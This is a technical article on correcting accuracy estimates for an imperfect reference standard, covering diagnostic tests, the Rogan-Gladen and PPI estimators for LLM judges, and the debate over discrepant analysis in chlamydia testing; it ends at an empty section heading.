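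Each source has its own weakness. Prepared samples show whether a PCR test reacts to other viruses, but not how often a nurse's swab misses the infected spot. One source for the 90% sensitivity of PCR was a study by Kanji and colleagues (2021) of patients who tested negative and then positive within the incubation period. The researchers retested the negative samples with three other PCR tests, and counted the first result as a miss if at least two of the three were positive. Retesting can't find virus that the swab never picked up, so the true sensitivity may well be lower than 90%, in which case the antigen test missed an even larger share of infections.

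Error rates that are correct for one group of patients may not hold for another. The biopsy figures in the anal cytology study came from research on colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, and it is hard to be confident that they hold to within two points for anal biopsies in HIV patients. The dental study took its rates from earlier publications, at least two of which reported laboratory work. Laboratory conditions may have differed from those of a dentist's examination of a child, which could explain the prevalence estimate of 120%. A reference can also be more sensitive to severe cases than to mild ones, so its sensitivity measured in a hospital may overstate its sensitivity in a screening programme.

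### Answer keys and human graders with known error rates

The same formulas apply to a model that flags abusive comments, if someone has measured how often the annotators miss abuse and how often they label non-abusive comments as abusive. The correction is simpler for questions with free-form answers, where two wrong answers almost never match. If the model's errors are independent of the answer key's, the score is the model's true accuracy multiplied by the key's accuracy, so a score of 76% against a key that is 95% correct means a true accuracy of 80%.

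For strong models, this correction is also sensitive to small errors in the key's estimated accuracy. A score of 94% becomes 98.9% if the key is 95% correct, 100% if it is 94% correct, and 101% if it is 93% correct. To tell whether such a model still makes mistakes, an evaluator would need a very precise estimate of the key's error rate.

For an AI judge, the reference is the human grading in the calibration set. Most methods treat those grades as the truth, and Lee and colleagues leave human disagreement to future work. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a correction for human errors. Let A be the share of answers that are correct and that the judge passes, and B the share that are incorrect and that the judge passes. If judge and humans err independently, then

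P(judge passes, human marks correct) = Se of human × A + (1 − Sp of human) × B

P(judge passes, human marks incorrect) = (1 − Se of human) × A + Sp of human × B

Choi and colleagues write these as a two-by-two matrix of human error rates multiplying A and B. The matrix can be inverted unless J is 0, which means the human grades are useless. Dividing A by the true share of correct answers gives the judge's sensitivity, and dividing B by the share of incorrect ones gives its false-positive rate. This is the Gart-Buck correction again, with the judge as the index test and the humans as the reference.

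Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct. The judge passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The humans accept 95% of correct answers and reject 90% of incorrect ones. If their errors are independent, the judge and humans both pass 607.5 answers on average, and the humans mark 695 as correct. The judge's measured sensitivity is therefore 87.4%, and its measured specificity is 63.1%. An evaluator who used these figures to correct the pass rate of another model whose true accuracy is 90% would report about 93%. The matrix correction gives A = 0.63 and B = 0.09, which recover the judge's true sensitivity of 0.63/0.7 = 90% and false-positive rate of 0.09/0.3 = 30%.

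But the same answers, such as a fluent argument with a hidden mistake, may fool both humans and AI judges. Suppose the judge also passes all 30 incorrect answers that the humans accept. The measured sensitivity and specificity are then 90.4% and 70.0%, which happen to be almost exactly right, and the correction moves them away from the true values, to 93.5% and 78.2%. Choi and colleagues did not test their correction on real human errors. Their experiments used multiple-choice benchmarks and took the stored answers as the truth.

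Someone must also measure the human error rates. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on a set of answers whose correctness has been settled by adjudication, and they show that grading more answers outside this set doesn't remove the uncertainty about the human rates. If the human rates are unknown and each answer has only one human grade, the model's accuracy can't be determined without further assumptions. Medical researchers have tried using agreement between experts instead. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* gives a correction based on kappa, a measure of how far experts agree beyond chance, for studies in which both the test and the reference depend on unreliable expert readings. In AI evaluation, it is easy to have several people grade the same answers, but if they all make the same mistake, it counts as perfect agreement.

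Evaluators can also work with ranges for the judge's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to intervals calculated from the human-graded answers. This restriction adds some bias but makes the estimates more stable. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that also treat the judge as equally reliable on all answers. A second version, which lets the judge's reliability vary with its confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30%.

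These intervals account for the small number of human grades but not for mistakes in them. They get narrower as people grade more answers, even if the grades are wrong. In the calibration set above, with independent errors, a 75% interval (the level Shen and colleagues use) for the judge's sensitivity would run from about 86% to 89%, which excludes the true value of 90%.

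## How is a pass rate corrected for the grader's errors?

The Rogan-Gladen estimator turns an AI judge's pass rate, the share of a model's answers that the judge marks correct, into an estimate of the model's true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it for disease surveys in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

### From the pass rate to the accuracy

A judge can pass an answer that is correct, which happens with probability accuracy × Se, or one that is incorrect, which happens with probability (1 − accuracy) × (1 − Sp). By the law of total probability, the expected pass rate is the sum of the two:

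pass rate = accuracy × Se + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain the accuracy gives

pass rate = (1 − Sp) + accuracy × J

A model that is always wrong still gets a pass rate of 1 − Sp, and each additional point of accuracy raises the pass rate by J points. Solving for the accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

**estimated accuracy = (pass rate + Sp − 1) / J**

Suppose the judge from the first section (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7, J = 0.6) passes 500 of a model's 1,000 answers. If all the answers were incorrect, it would still pass 300. Each correct answer adds 0.6 to the expected number of passes, so the other 200 passes imply 200/0.6, or about 333, correct answers. The estimated accuracy is therefore 33%, compared with a raw pass rate of 50%. This is the same calculation that gave 1,000 infected specimens in the previous section, with the judge in place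 of the reference.

The raw pass rate can be too high or too low, depending on how good the model is. For this judge:

| True accuracy | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues show that the bias changes sign where the accuracy equals (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is 75% here. At that accuracy, the judge wrongly passes 30% of the 25% of answers that are incorrect and wrongly rejects 10% of the 75% that are correct. Each error affects 7.5% of all answers, so the two cancel. The pass rate is too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it. The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models, so two models with accuracies of 60% and 90% have pass rates only 18 points apart.

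### How uncertain is the corrected figure?

Evaluators usually estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, so chance affects both rates as well as the pass rate. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected accuracy:

**variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n + (1 − accuracy)² × Sp × (1 − Sp) / m₀ + accuracy² × Se × (1 − Se) / m₁] / J²**

Here n is the number of test answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set.

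Suppose the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the test set is so large that the first term is negligible. For the judge that passed half the answers, the bracket is 0.00103. Taking its square root, 0.032, and dividing by J gives a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 44%. Running the judge on more test answers can't narrow this interval. About nine tenths of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity, because most of this model's answers are incorrect.

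This simple interval can be unreliable when the calibration set is small. Lee and colleagues use a better one, which Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind the sensitivity, does the same for the specificity, and adds about two of each to the test set. The adjusted figures go into the formulas above, and the interval is

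adjusted accuracy + shift ± 1.96 × √(adjusted variance)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. The shift is 2 × 1.96² × [accuracy × Se × (1 − Se) / m₁ − (1 − accuracy) × Sp × (1 − Sp) / m₀], also calculated from the adjusted figures. In the example it moves the centre down by 0.8 points, and the interval becomes 22% to 43%.

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The Lang-Reiczigel interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the accuracy where the judge's errors cancel.

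The division by J explains why weak judges give such uncertain results. When J is 0.2, a difference of 10 points in accuracy moves the pass rate by only 2 points. The formula has to multiply those 2 points by five, and it multiplies any error in them by five as well. The standard error therefore grows roughly as 1/J. These are the standard errors for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, again with 100 calibration answers of each kind and a very large test set:

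| Judge's sensitivity and specificity (equal) | J | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.7 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 4.7 points |
| 70% | 0.4 | 8.1 points |
| 60% | 0.2 | 17.3 points |

An evaluator could also ignore the judge, have humans grade 200 of the model's answers at random, and report the share that are correct. The standard error would then be 3.5 points, which is better than in the last three rows. Lee and colleagues found that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be above 0.71 for the judge to be worth using, even in the most favourable case, a model with 50% accuracy. With a J of 0.9, the corrected pass rate is better than human grading only when the model's accuracy is between about 6% and 94%. For a model that is right 97% of the time, it would be better to have humans grade its answers directly.

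They also checked seven AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. The goal was to estimate a model's win rate, treating the votes as the truth. None of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat human grading, though the stronger ones came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

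How evaluators divide the calibration set also matters. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For the judge that passed half the answers, the ratio is √3, or about 127 incorrect answers and 73 correct ones. This lowers the standard error from 5.4 to 4.9 points. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges, and the exact optimum here, about 151 incorrect and 49 correct, gives 4.8. To apply the rule, the evaluator first needs rough error rates from a small pilot of perhaps ten answers of each kind. Evaluators don't know whether an answer is correct until it is graded, so they can only influence the mix, for example by taking more answers from a weak model.

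### When correcting makes the estimate worse

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can increase the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Matthias Greiner showed this for the Rogan-Gladen correction in 2003, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026).

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives an expected pass rate of 72%, only 2 points too high. The corrected estimate has almost no bias, but its standard error is 4.2 points with 100 calibration answers of each kind. With a very large test set, the raw pass rate has the lower mean squared error whenever the true accuracy is between about 65% and 86%. With 1,000 calibration answers of each kind, this range shrinks to 72–78%.

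This is a weak argument for reporting raw pass rates, because the evaluator doesn't know whether the accuracy is in the favourable range. Having the judge grade more answers also narrows the confidence interval around the raw rate without changing the bias.

Like the corrections in the previous section, this one can produce impossible values. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 should pass at least 30% of any large set of answers, so a pass rate of 25% gives an estimated accuracy of −8%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this estimator, warns about such results.

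No correction is possible if the grader never responds to the errors it should detect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check was supposed to flag bad conversations, so the condition here is "defective", and sensitivity is the share of defects that the check flags. It flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With a flagged share of zero, the estimator gives (Sp − 1)/J, which is zero or negative for any check with a positive J.

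A count of zero can be informative if the check's sensitivity is known. If the check caught half of all defective conversations, then no flags in 100 conversations would mean that at most about 6% were defective. But this check had caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero, in which case any defect rate would fit the data.

An AI judge scored the conversations for quality, but because of a mistake in how the system was built, the check never used those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and the check flagged none of those 125. An evaluator could calibrate the judge's notes against human grades and use them to estimate a defect rate, which isn't possible with the check's verdicts.

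### Prediction-powered inference

The main rival to the Rogan-Gladen estimator is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator takes a random sample of the model's own answers and has both humans and the judge grade them. The difference between the two pass rates shows how far the judge is off on average, and the evaluator subtracts this from the judge's pass rate on the large test set:

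estimated accuracy = pass rate on test set − (judge's pass rate on sample − humans' pass rate on sample)

For example, suppose the judge passes 50% of the test set. In a sample of 200 answers, it passes 102 and the humans pass 68. The judge passes 34 too many answers in 200, or 17 percentage points, so the estimated accuracy is 50% minus 17 points, or 33%.

A refined version, PPI++, uses a weight, λ, to decide how much to rely on the judge:

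**estimated accuracy = humans' pass rate on sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on test set − judge's pass rate on sample)**

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and the estimate comes from the human grades alone. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. Fiedler shows that setting λ to 1/J gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen estimator, so all these methods differ only in the weight they give to the judge. For a model with 33% accuracy, the judge from the earlier example, 200 randomly chosen calibration answers and a very large test set, the results are:

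| Method | λ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 0 | 3.3 points |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | 2.7 points |
| PPI | 1 | 3.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 4.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator does worst because it uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though those grades also show directly how often the model is right. PPI++ uses both kinds of information. When the judge is useless, λ falls to 0 and the estimate relies on the human grades alone.

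Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that when grades are either correct or incorrect, no standard method using the same data and assumptions can have a lower variance than PPI++. Estimating the accuracy and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood gives the same variance as PPI++ in large samples. The method of Shen and colleagues from the previous section is a restricted version of this maximum likelihood method, and it helps most when there are few human grades.

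The difference was large on real data. Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, and kept a random 10% of the votes for calibration. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate averaged 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The judges may not have helped even with PPI++, because the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration sample would alone give an interval about 25 points wide.

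### Can one calibration set serve several models?

PPI needs human grades for answers from the model under evaluation. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can use grades for another model's answers, provided that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Suppose the calibration answers come from the model with 33% accuracy, and the new model's true accuracy is 80%. The judge passes 78% of the new model's answers. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%, which is correct. PPI would subtract the 17 points by which the judge overrated the old model, giving 61%.

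Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept accuracy at 50% on the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% on the calibration set. The Rogan-Gladen estimates stayed unbiased, while PPI and two other methods that use calibration data became biased. The simulated judge had the same error rates throughout, so the results don't cover a real judge whose error rates differ between two models.

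Fiedler derives the resulting bias. If the evaluator uses error rates measured on model B to correct the pass rate of model A, then with a large calibration set

**bias in A's accuracy = [A's accuracy × (Se on A − Se on B) − (1 − A's accuracy) × (Sp on A − Sp on B)] / J on B**

He tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The models under evaluation were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without the final answer letter and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. The stored answers counted as the truth. These are the results for biology, where Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 (95% intervals in brackets):

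| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3's lead by raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

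With shared calibration, the worse model appears far better, and the confidence intervals exclude the true order. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The bias formula predicts that this difference would lower Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

The raw pass rates already had the models in the wrong order. When two models share a calibration set, the specificity in the numerator cancels out, and the estimated difference is the difference in pass rates divided by J. Using the same calibration set therefore widens the estimated gap but cannot correct a wrong order.

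Calibrating on each model separately avoided a confident wrong answer, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly with the same total number of human grades as the shared calibration, although it overstated Gemma 3's lead. Both of its estimates were too high, possibly because they rely on the same unlucky selection of calibration questions.

The J values may partly reflect how Fiedler set up the task. A model can reach the right letter by faulty reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning is then marked wrong. This would lower the judge's measured sensitivity even if it assessed the reasoning fairly.

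Fiedler recommends comparing J across models before sharing a calibration set, but shared calibration can be biased even when the difference in J is small. In mathematics, the two models' J values were 0.40 and 0.52 with Mistral Large as the judge and 0.64 and 0.67 with Gemma 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points. With shared calibration, Gemma 3's estimated accuracy was still 8.9 and 5.7 points lower than the other model's, with intervals that excluded zero. J can also be identical for two models when the judge is more lenient towards one of them. If the judge's sensitivity is 5 points higher and its specificity 5 points lower on that model, J is the same for both, but at a J of 0.5 shared calibration biases the comparison by 10 points.

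A judge can have different error rates on two models even if it can't identify which model it is grading. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions. A judge grading an agent reads the record of those actions, called the trajectory, and may make more mistakes on some kinds of trajectory than on others. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which one judge's sensitivity was 88% on the shortest third of trajectories and 36% on the longest third, though the analysis doesn't show that length itself was the cause. Such a judge would give too low a score to an agent that usually succeeds by a long route.

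Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict may not help. If the verdicts on a given trajectory are independent, taking the majority of three raises a sensitivity of 88% to 96% but lowers a sensitivity of 36% to 30%.

Evaluators could estimate separate error rates for each kind of trajectory, but this takes many human grades. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration grades, the kinds with at least five successes and five failures made up only 21% of the trajectories under evaluation. The average error in the estimated success rate was 18.8 points, and it was still 7.7 points with 4,800 grades.

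Ameur and colleagues prefer to have humans grade a random sample of each agent's own trajectories. A statistical model predicts success from the judge's verdict and the type of trajectory, and the human grades correct the average prediction, much as in PPI. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. When humans graded 12% of trajectories, the average error was about 2 points. In a separate simulation with four agents, using a single pair of error rates for all the agents never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts and was off by up to 24.5 points for one agent, while random human grading kept the bias below 0.3 points. These results come from partly synthetic data, and they have not yet tested the method on real agents with live judges.

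The choice between the methods depends largely on how many human grades each one needs. An evaluator who compares ten models and wants 200 human grades per calibration set needs 2,000 grades for PPI++, and another 200 for each new model. With a shared Rogan-Gladen calibration, 200 grades are enough for all the models, as long as the judge's error rates are stable across them. Checking that requires human grades from every model, which reduces the saving, and a small check may miss real differences. With 50 correct answers from each of two models, an evaluator would miss a 10-point difference in the judge's sensitivity more often than not if the sensitivity is around 90%.

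## Why does rechecking only the disagreements flatter a test?

Unlike the corrections described so far, discrepant analysis does not seem to need measured error rates. Evaluators run the index test and the reference on every specimen, recheck only the disagreements with a further test, called the resolver, and recompute sensitivity and specificity from the revised table. The recheck can raise the index test's figures but never lower them, and it always misses the specimens on which both tests were wrong. People do much the same when they repair an AI benchmark by checking only the questions where a model disagreed with the answer key.

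### How the method works

Bauwens, Stamm and colleagues compared PCR with culture. Both tests were positive in 32 men, only PCR in seven, only culture in one, and neither in 325. In the one-sided form of discrepant analysis, an evaluator retests only the seven men who were positive on the index test (PCR) and negative on the reference (culture). If the retest is positive for six of them, the evaluator counts those six as infected, which turns them from false positives into true positives. PCR's sensitivity then rises from 32/33 (97.0%) to 38/39 (97.4%), and its specificity rises from 325/332 (97.9%) to 325/326 (99.7%).

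In the two-sided form, the evaluator also retests the one man who was positive only on culture. If the resolver is negative, he is counted as uninfected, and the PCR test's only false negative becomes a true negative. Sensitivity is then 38/38, or 100%, after the evaluator has retested eight of the 365 men.

Rechecking only the disagreements appealed to people who evaluated DNA-based chlamydia tests because they knew that culture missed many infections and that an uncorrected study counted these as false positives when the new test detected them. Retesting could show which of the apparent false positives were real infections.

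Rechecking the disagreements also looks like an efficient use of laboratory time. When two yes-or-no tests disagree, one of them must be wrong, whereas most agreements are correct. The 10,000 specimens from the earlier sections show how well the recheck finds the reference's mistakes:

| Index test | Reference | Specimens | Reference wrong | Retested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 609 | 9 | No |
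| Positive | Negative | 641 | 200 | Yes, in both forms |
| Negative | Positive | 321 | 171 | Only in the two-sided form |
| Negative | Negative | 8,429 | 50 | No |

With 962 retests, a perfect resolver finds 371 of the reference's 430 errors. Retesting the other 9,038 specimens would reveal only 59 more.

### The errors that remain

Those 59 errors are enough to bias the result, because every one of them favours the index test. In 50 cases, both tests missed an infection, and the study counts the index test's mistake as a true negative. In the other nine, both tests gave a false positive, and the study counts the index test's result as a true positive.

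After a two-sided recheck with a perfect resolver, the study counts 959 specimens as infected. These are the 609 on which both tests were positive, plus 200 and 150 from the two groups of disagreements. The index test is positive on 809 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 84.4%, compared with a true 80%. The study counts the other 9,041 specimens as uninfected. The index test is negative on 8,600 of those, so its estimated specificity is 95.1%, compared with a true 95%.

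The general formulas for a perfect resolver are:

**resolved Se = (true positives + shared false positives) / (true positives + shared false positives + missed infections − infections missed by both)**

**resolved Sp = (true negatives + infections missed by both) / (true negatives + infections missed by both + false positives − shared false positives)**

"True" and "false" here refer to the specimen's real status. In the example, the first formula gives (800 + 9) / (800 + 9 + 200 − 50) = 809/959. Shared errors raise the count of correct results and lower the count of mistakes, so both figures are too high unless the two tests never err together. A better resolver can't remove this bias, because the resolver in these formulas is already perfect.

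Most of the error in the sensitivity estimate comes from the infections that both tests missed. The index test missed 200 infections, and the reference, which misses a quarter of all infections, missed about a quarter of those too, so the study records 150 misses. If the reference had detected only half of all infections, the study would have recorded 100 misses and a sensitivity of about 89%. A less accurate reference can therefore raise the index test's measured sensitivity. Specificity hardly changes because 50 extra true negatives make little difference among 8,600.

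The one-sided form leaves the reference's 180 false positives in the infected column, and the index test was negative on 171 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 809/1,130, or 71.6%, which is higher than the uncorrected 65.5% but still well below the true value. The estimated specificity is 95.0%.

### The index test helps to define the truth

A two-sided recheck classes a specimen as infected if at least two of the three tests are positive. If the index test and the reference agree, they already form a majority, so the resolver's result matters only when they disagree. Subtil and colleagues' formula for the revised reference includes the index test's own result, so the evaluator scores the index test against a standard that it helped determine. Running the resolver on all 10,000 specimens would produce the same classifications if the evaluator still took the majority.

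This makes the errors of the index test and the revised reference dependent, even when all three tests err independently. The formula that Subtil and colleagues give for the covariance among infected specimens simplifies, for independent tests, to

**covariance = Se of index test × (1 − Se of index test) × P(reference and resolver disagree)**

The index test determines the outcome exactly when the reference and the resolver disagree. In the example, the reference disagrees with a perfect resolver on 25% of infected specimens, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.04.

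The revised reference is wrong on 59 specimens, down from 430, and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%. If its errors were independent of the index test's, the index test's measured sensitivity would be 79.3%, very close to the true value. The measured sensitivity is instead 84.4%, because the revised reference is wrong only on specimens where the index test is also wrong.

A coin toss in place of the index test shows the effect. It is positive on half of all specimens, whatever their status, so its true sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. An uncorrected comparison with the reference would also give 50% for both, because errors in the reference don't lower the measured accuracy of a useless test. After a two-sided recheck with a perfect resolver, the coin has a sensitivity of 590/965, or 61%, and a specificity of 51%. The coin and the reference both miss 125 infections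 and share 90 false positives, and because the recheck skips agreements, all of these count as correct results for the coin.

Changing the resolver instead of the index test gives these results for the same 10,000 specimens:

| Resolver | Sensitivity (truly 80%) | Specificity (truly 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 65.5% | 92.9% |
| Always repeats the reference | 65.5% | 92.9% |
| Perfect | 84.4% | 95.1% |
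| Coin toss | 85.3% | 96.4% |
| Perfect, except that it repeats a third of the index test's errors | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Always repeats the index test | 100% | 100% |

Settling the disagreements by coin toss improves the index test's measured performance more than a perfect resolver does. Before the recheck, every disagreement counts as a mistake by the index test, so the resolver can only confirm the mistake or remove it, and a coin toss removes half of them. A rise in sensitivity after discrepant analysis is therefore not evidence that the resolver found any real errors in the reference standard.

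The last two rows matter most in practice. If the resolver is another DNA-based test run on the same specimen, contamination with another patient's DNA could make both tests positive. The resolver would then appear to confirm an infection the patient doesn't have.

### The chlamydia dispute

Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, published in *The Lancet*, that evaluators of chlamydia tests should not adopt the method because its estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too high even when a perfect test resolves the disagreements. The formulas above confirm this for the two-sided form. Subtil and colleagues cite William Miller's 1998 critique, subtitled "when two wrongs don't make a right", for the objection that the index test helps to construct its own reference.

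Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and that its size and direction depend predictably on the sensitivity and specificity of all three tests. When few specimens are abnormal, the bias particularly affects sensitivity and the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct.

Suppose only 1% of the 10,000 specimens are infected, and the resolver repeats a third of the index test's errors. The resolver then confirms about 162 of the index test's false positives, which is more than the 100 real infections. The measured sensitivity rises to 96%, compared with 90.5% at a prevalence of 10%. The measured positive predictive value is 44%, but only 14% of the index test's positive results are correct.

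Green, Black and Johnson (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*. They studied the one-sided form under conditions typical of chlamydia research, with culture as the reference. They found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. The result for sensitivity depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

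The 10,000 specimens reproduce both findings. This is the index test's measured sensitivity when only the reference's specificity changes and the resolver is perfect:

| Specificity of the reference | Uncorrected | One-sided recheck | Two-sided recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 99.5% | 75.8% | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| 99% | 72.0% | 77.4% | 84.3% |
| 98% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 84.4% |

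If culture never gives a false positive, the uncorrected sensitivity is right, and discrepant analysis makes it 4.2 points too high. If culture's specificity is about 99.4%, the one-sided recheck happens to give the right answer, because the infections that both tests missed raise the estimate as much as culture's false positives lower it. At lower specificities, the one-sided estimate is too low. Green and colleagues describe the two effects as competing biases that discrepant analysis does not fully take into account.

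In this example, the uncorrected sensitivity is closer to the truth than the one-sided figure only if culture's specificity is above about 99.7%. Few evaluators could know whether it is, because measuring a specificity near that level to within 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,500 specimens known to be uninfected. The choice is easier for the test's specificity, because the one-sided recheck gives about 95%, the true value, while the uncorrected figure is about 93% in every row.

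Much of the disagreement therefore comes from asking different questions. Hadgu argued that the method is biased and that a better resolver can't remove the bias. Green and colleagues compared this bias with the bias that would remain without the recheck. Their result supports using the method to estimate a chlamydia test's specificity, but it gives little reason to trust the estimate of sensitivity, the figure that had made the new tests attractive.

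The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a joint meeting of its advisory panels on discrepant results in February 1998, the month Green and colleagues published their paper. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), two of whom worked for the diagnostics company Becton Dickinson, tried to settle the direction of the bias. They showed that the resolved figures are always higher than the uncorrected ones, but that neither set is guaranteed to be less biased. This is compatible with Lipman and Astles's finding that the bias is "usually" positive, because Lipman and Astles compared the resolved figures with the truth, not with the uncorrected ones. In the example, the one-sided recheck raises sensitivity by 6 points and still leaves it 8 points too low.

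The argument continued in the journals. McAdam's commentary *Discrepant analysis: how can we test a test?* appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Microbiology* in June 2000. Hadgu followed in November with a letter, *Discrepant analysis is an inappropriate and unscientific method*, and Sternberg with another in 2001, *Discrepant analysis is still at large*. Schachter answered the critics with *In defense of discrepant analysis* in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. Subtil and colleagues describe that defence as a rare exception in a literature that mostly discouraged the method.

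### Is a biased correction better than none?

Subtil and colleagues included discrepant analysis in their study despite the criticism because the idea behind it is intuitive. They compared it with an uncorrected reference and with two ways of combining the reference and the resolver into a composite. They used the values mentioned earlier, based on chlamydia, tuberculosis and pneumonia studies, and a resolver no better than the reference. Surprisingly, discrepant analysis was the best choice in some scenarios.

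The index test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but the uncorrected estimates are about 56% and 86%. A two-sided recheck gives 93.8% and 89.5%. When Subtil and colleagues varied the prevalence and the quality of the reference, the recheck overestimated sensitivity by about 2 to 5 points and usually underestimated specificity slightly. They judged discrepant analysis the best of the four methods when all the tests erred independently, except in a few limited cases.

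For the 10,000 specimens, discrepant analysis with a perfect resolver also comes closer to the true sensitivity. Its estimate is 4.4 points too high, while the uncorrected figure is 14.5 points too low. Someone who cared only about the size of the error would choose discrepant analysis.

This advantage depends on independent errors, however. Suppose that some specimens contain so few bacteria that both tests miss them, and that the number of infections missed by both is 150 instead of 50. Each test still misses as many infections as before. The results for sensitivity are now very different:

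| | Uncorrected | Two-sided recheck, perfect resolver |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests miss 50 infections (independent errors) | 65.5% (14.5 points too low) | 84.4% (4.4 points too high) |
| Both tests miss 150 infections | 76.2% (3.8 points too low) | 94.2% (14.2 points too high) |

Discrepant analysis is now further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. Shared misses raise the uncorrected sensitivity towards the true value because they offset the effect of the reference's false positives. In discrepant analysis, the recheck has already removed those false positives, so each additional shared miss pushes the estimate further above the true value. The two methods are about equally far off when both tests miss the same 100 infections, half of those the index test misses.

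Subtil and colleagues also found that discrepant analysis lost its advantage in estimating sensitivity when the index test and the reference tended to miss the same infections. They did not examine a resolver that shares errors with the index test, a situation that can push estimates of both sensitivity and specificity to 100%. Their favourable result therefore applies when the three tests fail for unrelated reasons, which may be far from true when a study of one DNA-based test uses another as the resolver.

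Subtil and colleagues consider it ethically worse to overestimate a medical test's accuracy than to underestimate it. If doctors think that a test misses 6% of infections when it really misses 20%, they will send infected patients home without treatment. An underestimate may delay the adoption of a useful test, but it is less likely to give anyone false confidence. Subtil and colleagues suggest that discrepant analysis could be more acceptable in fields where an overestimate does less harm.

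### Why critics called it unscientific

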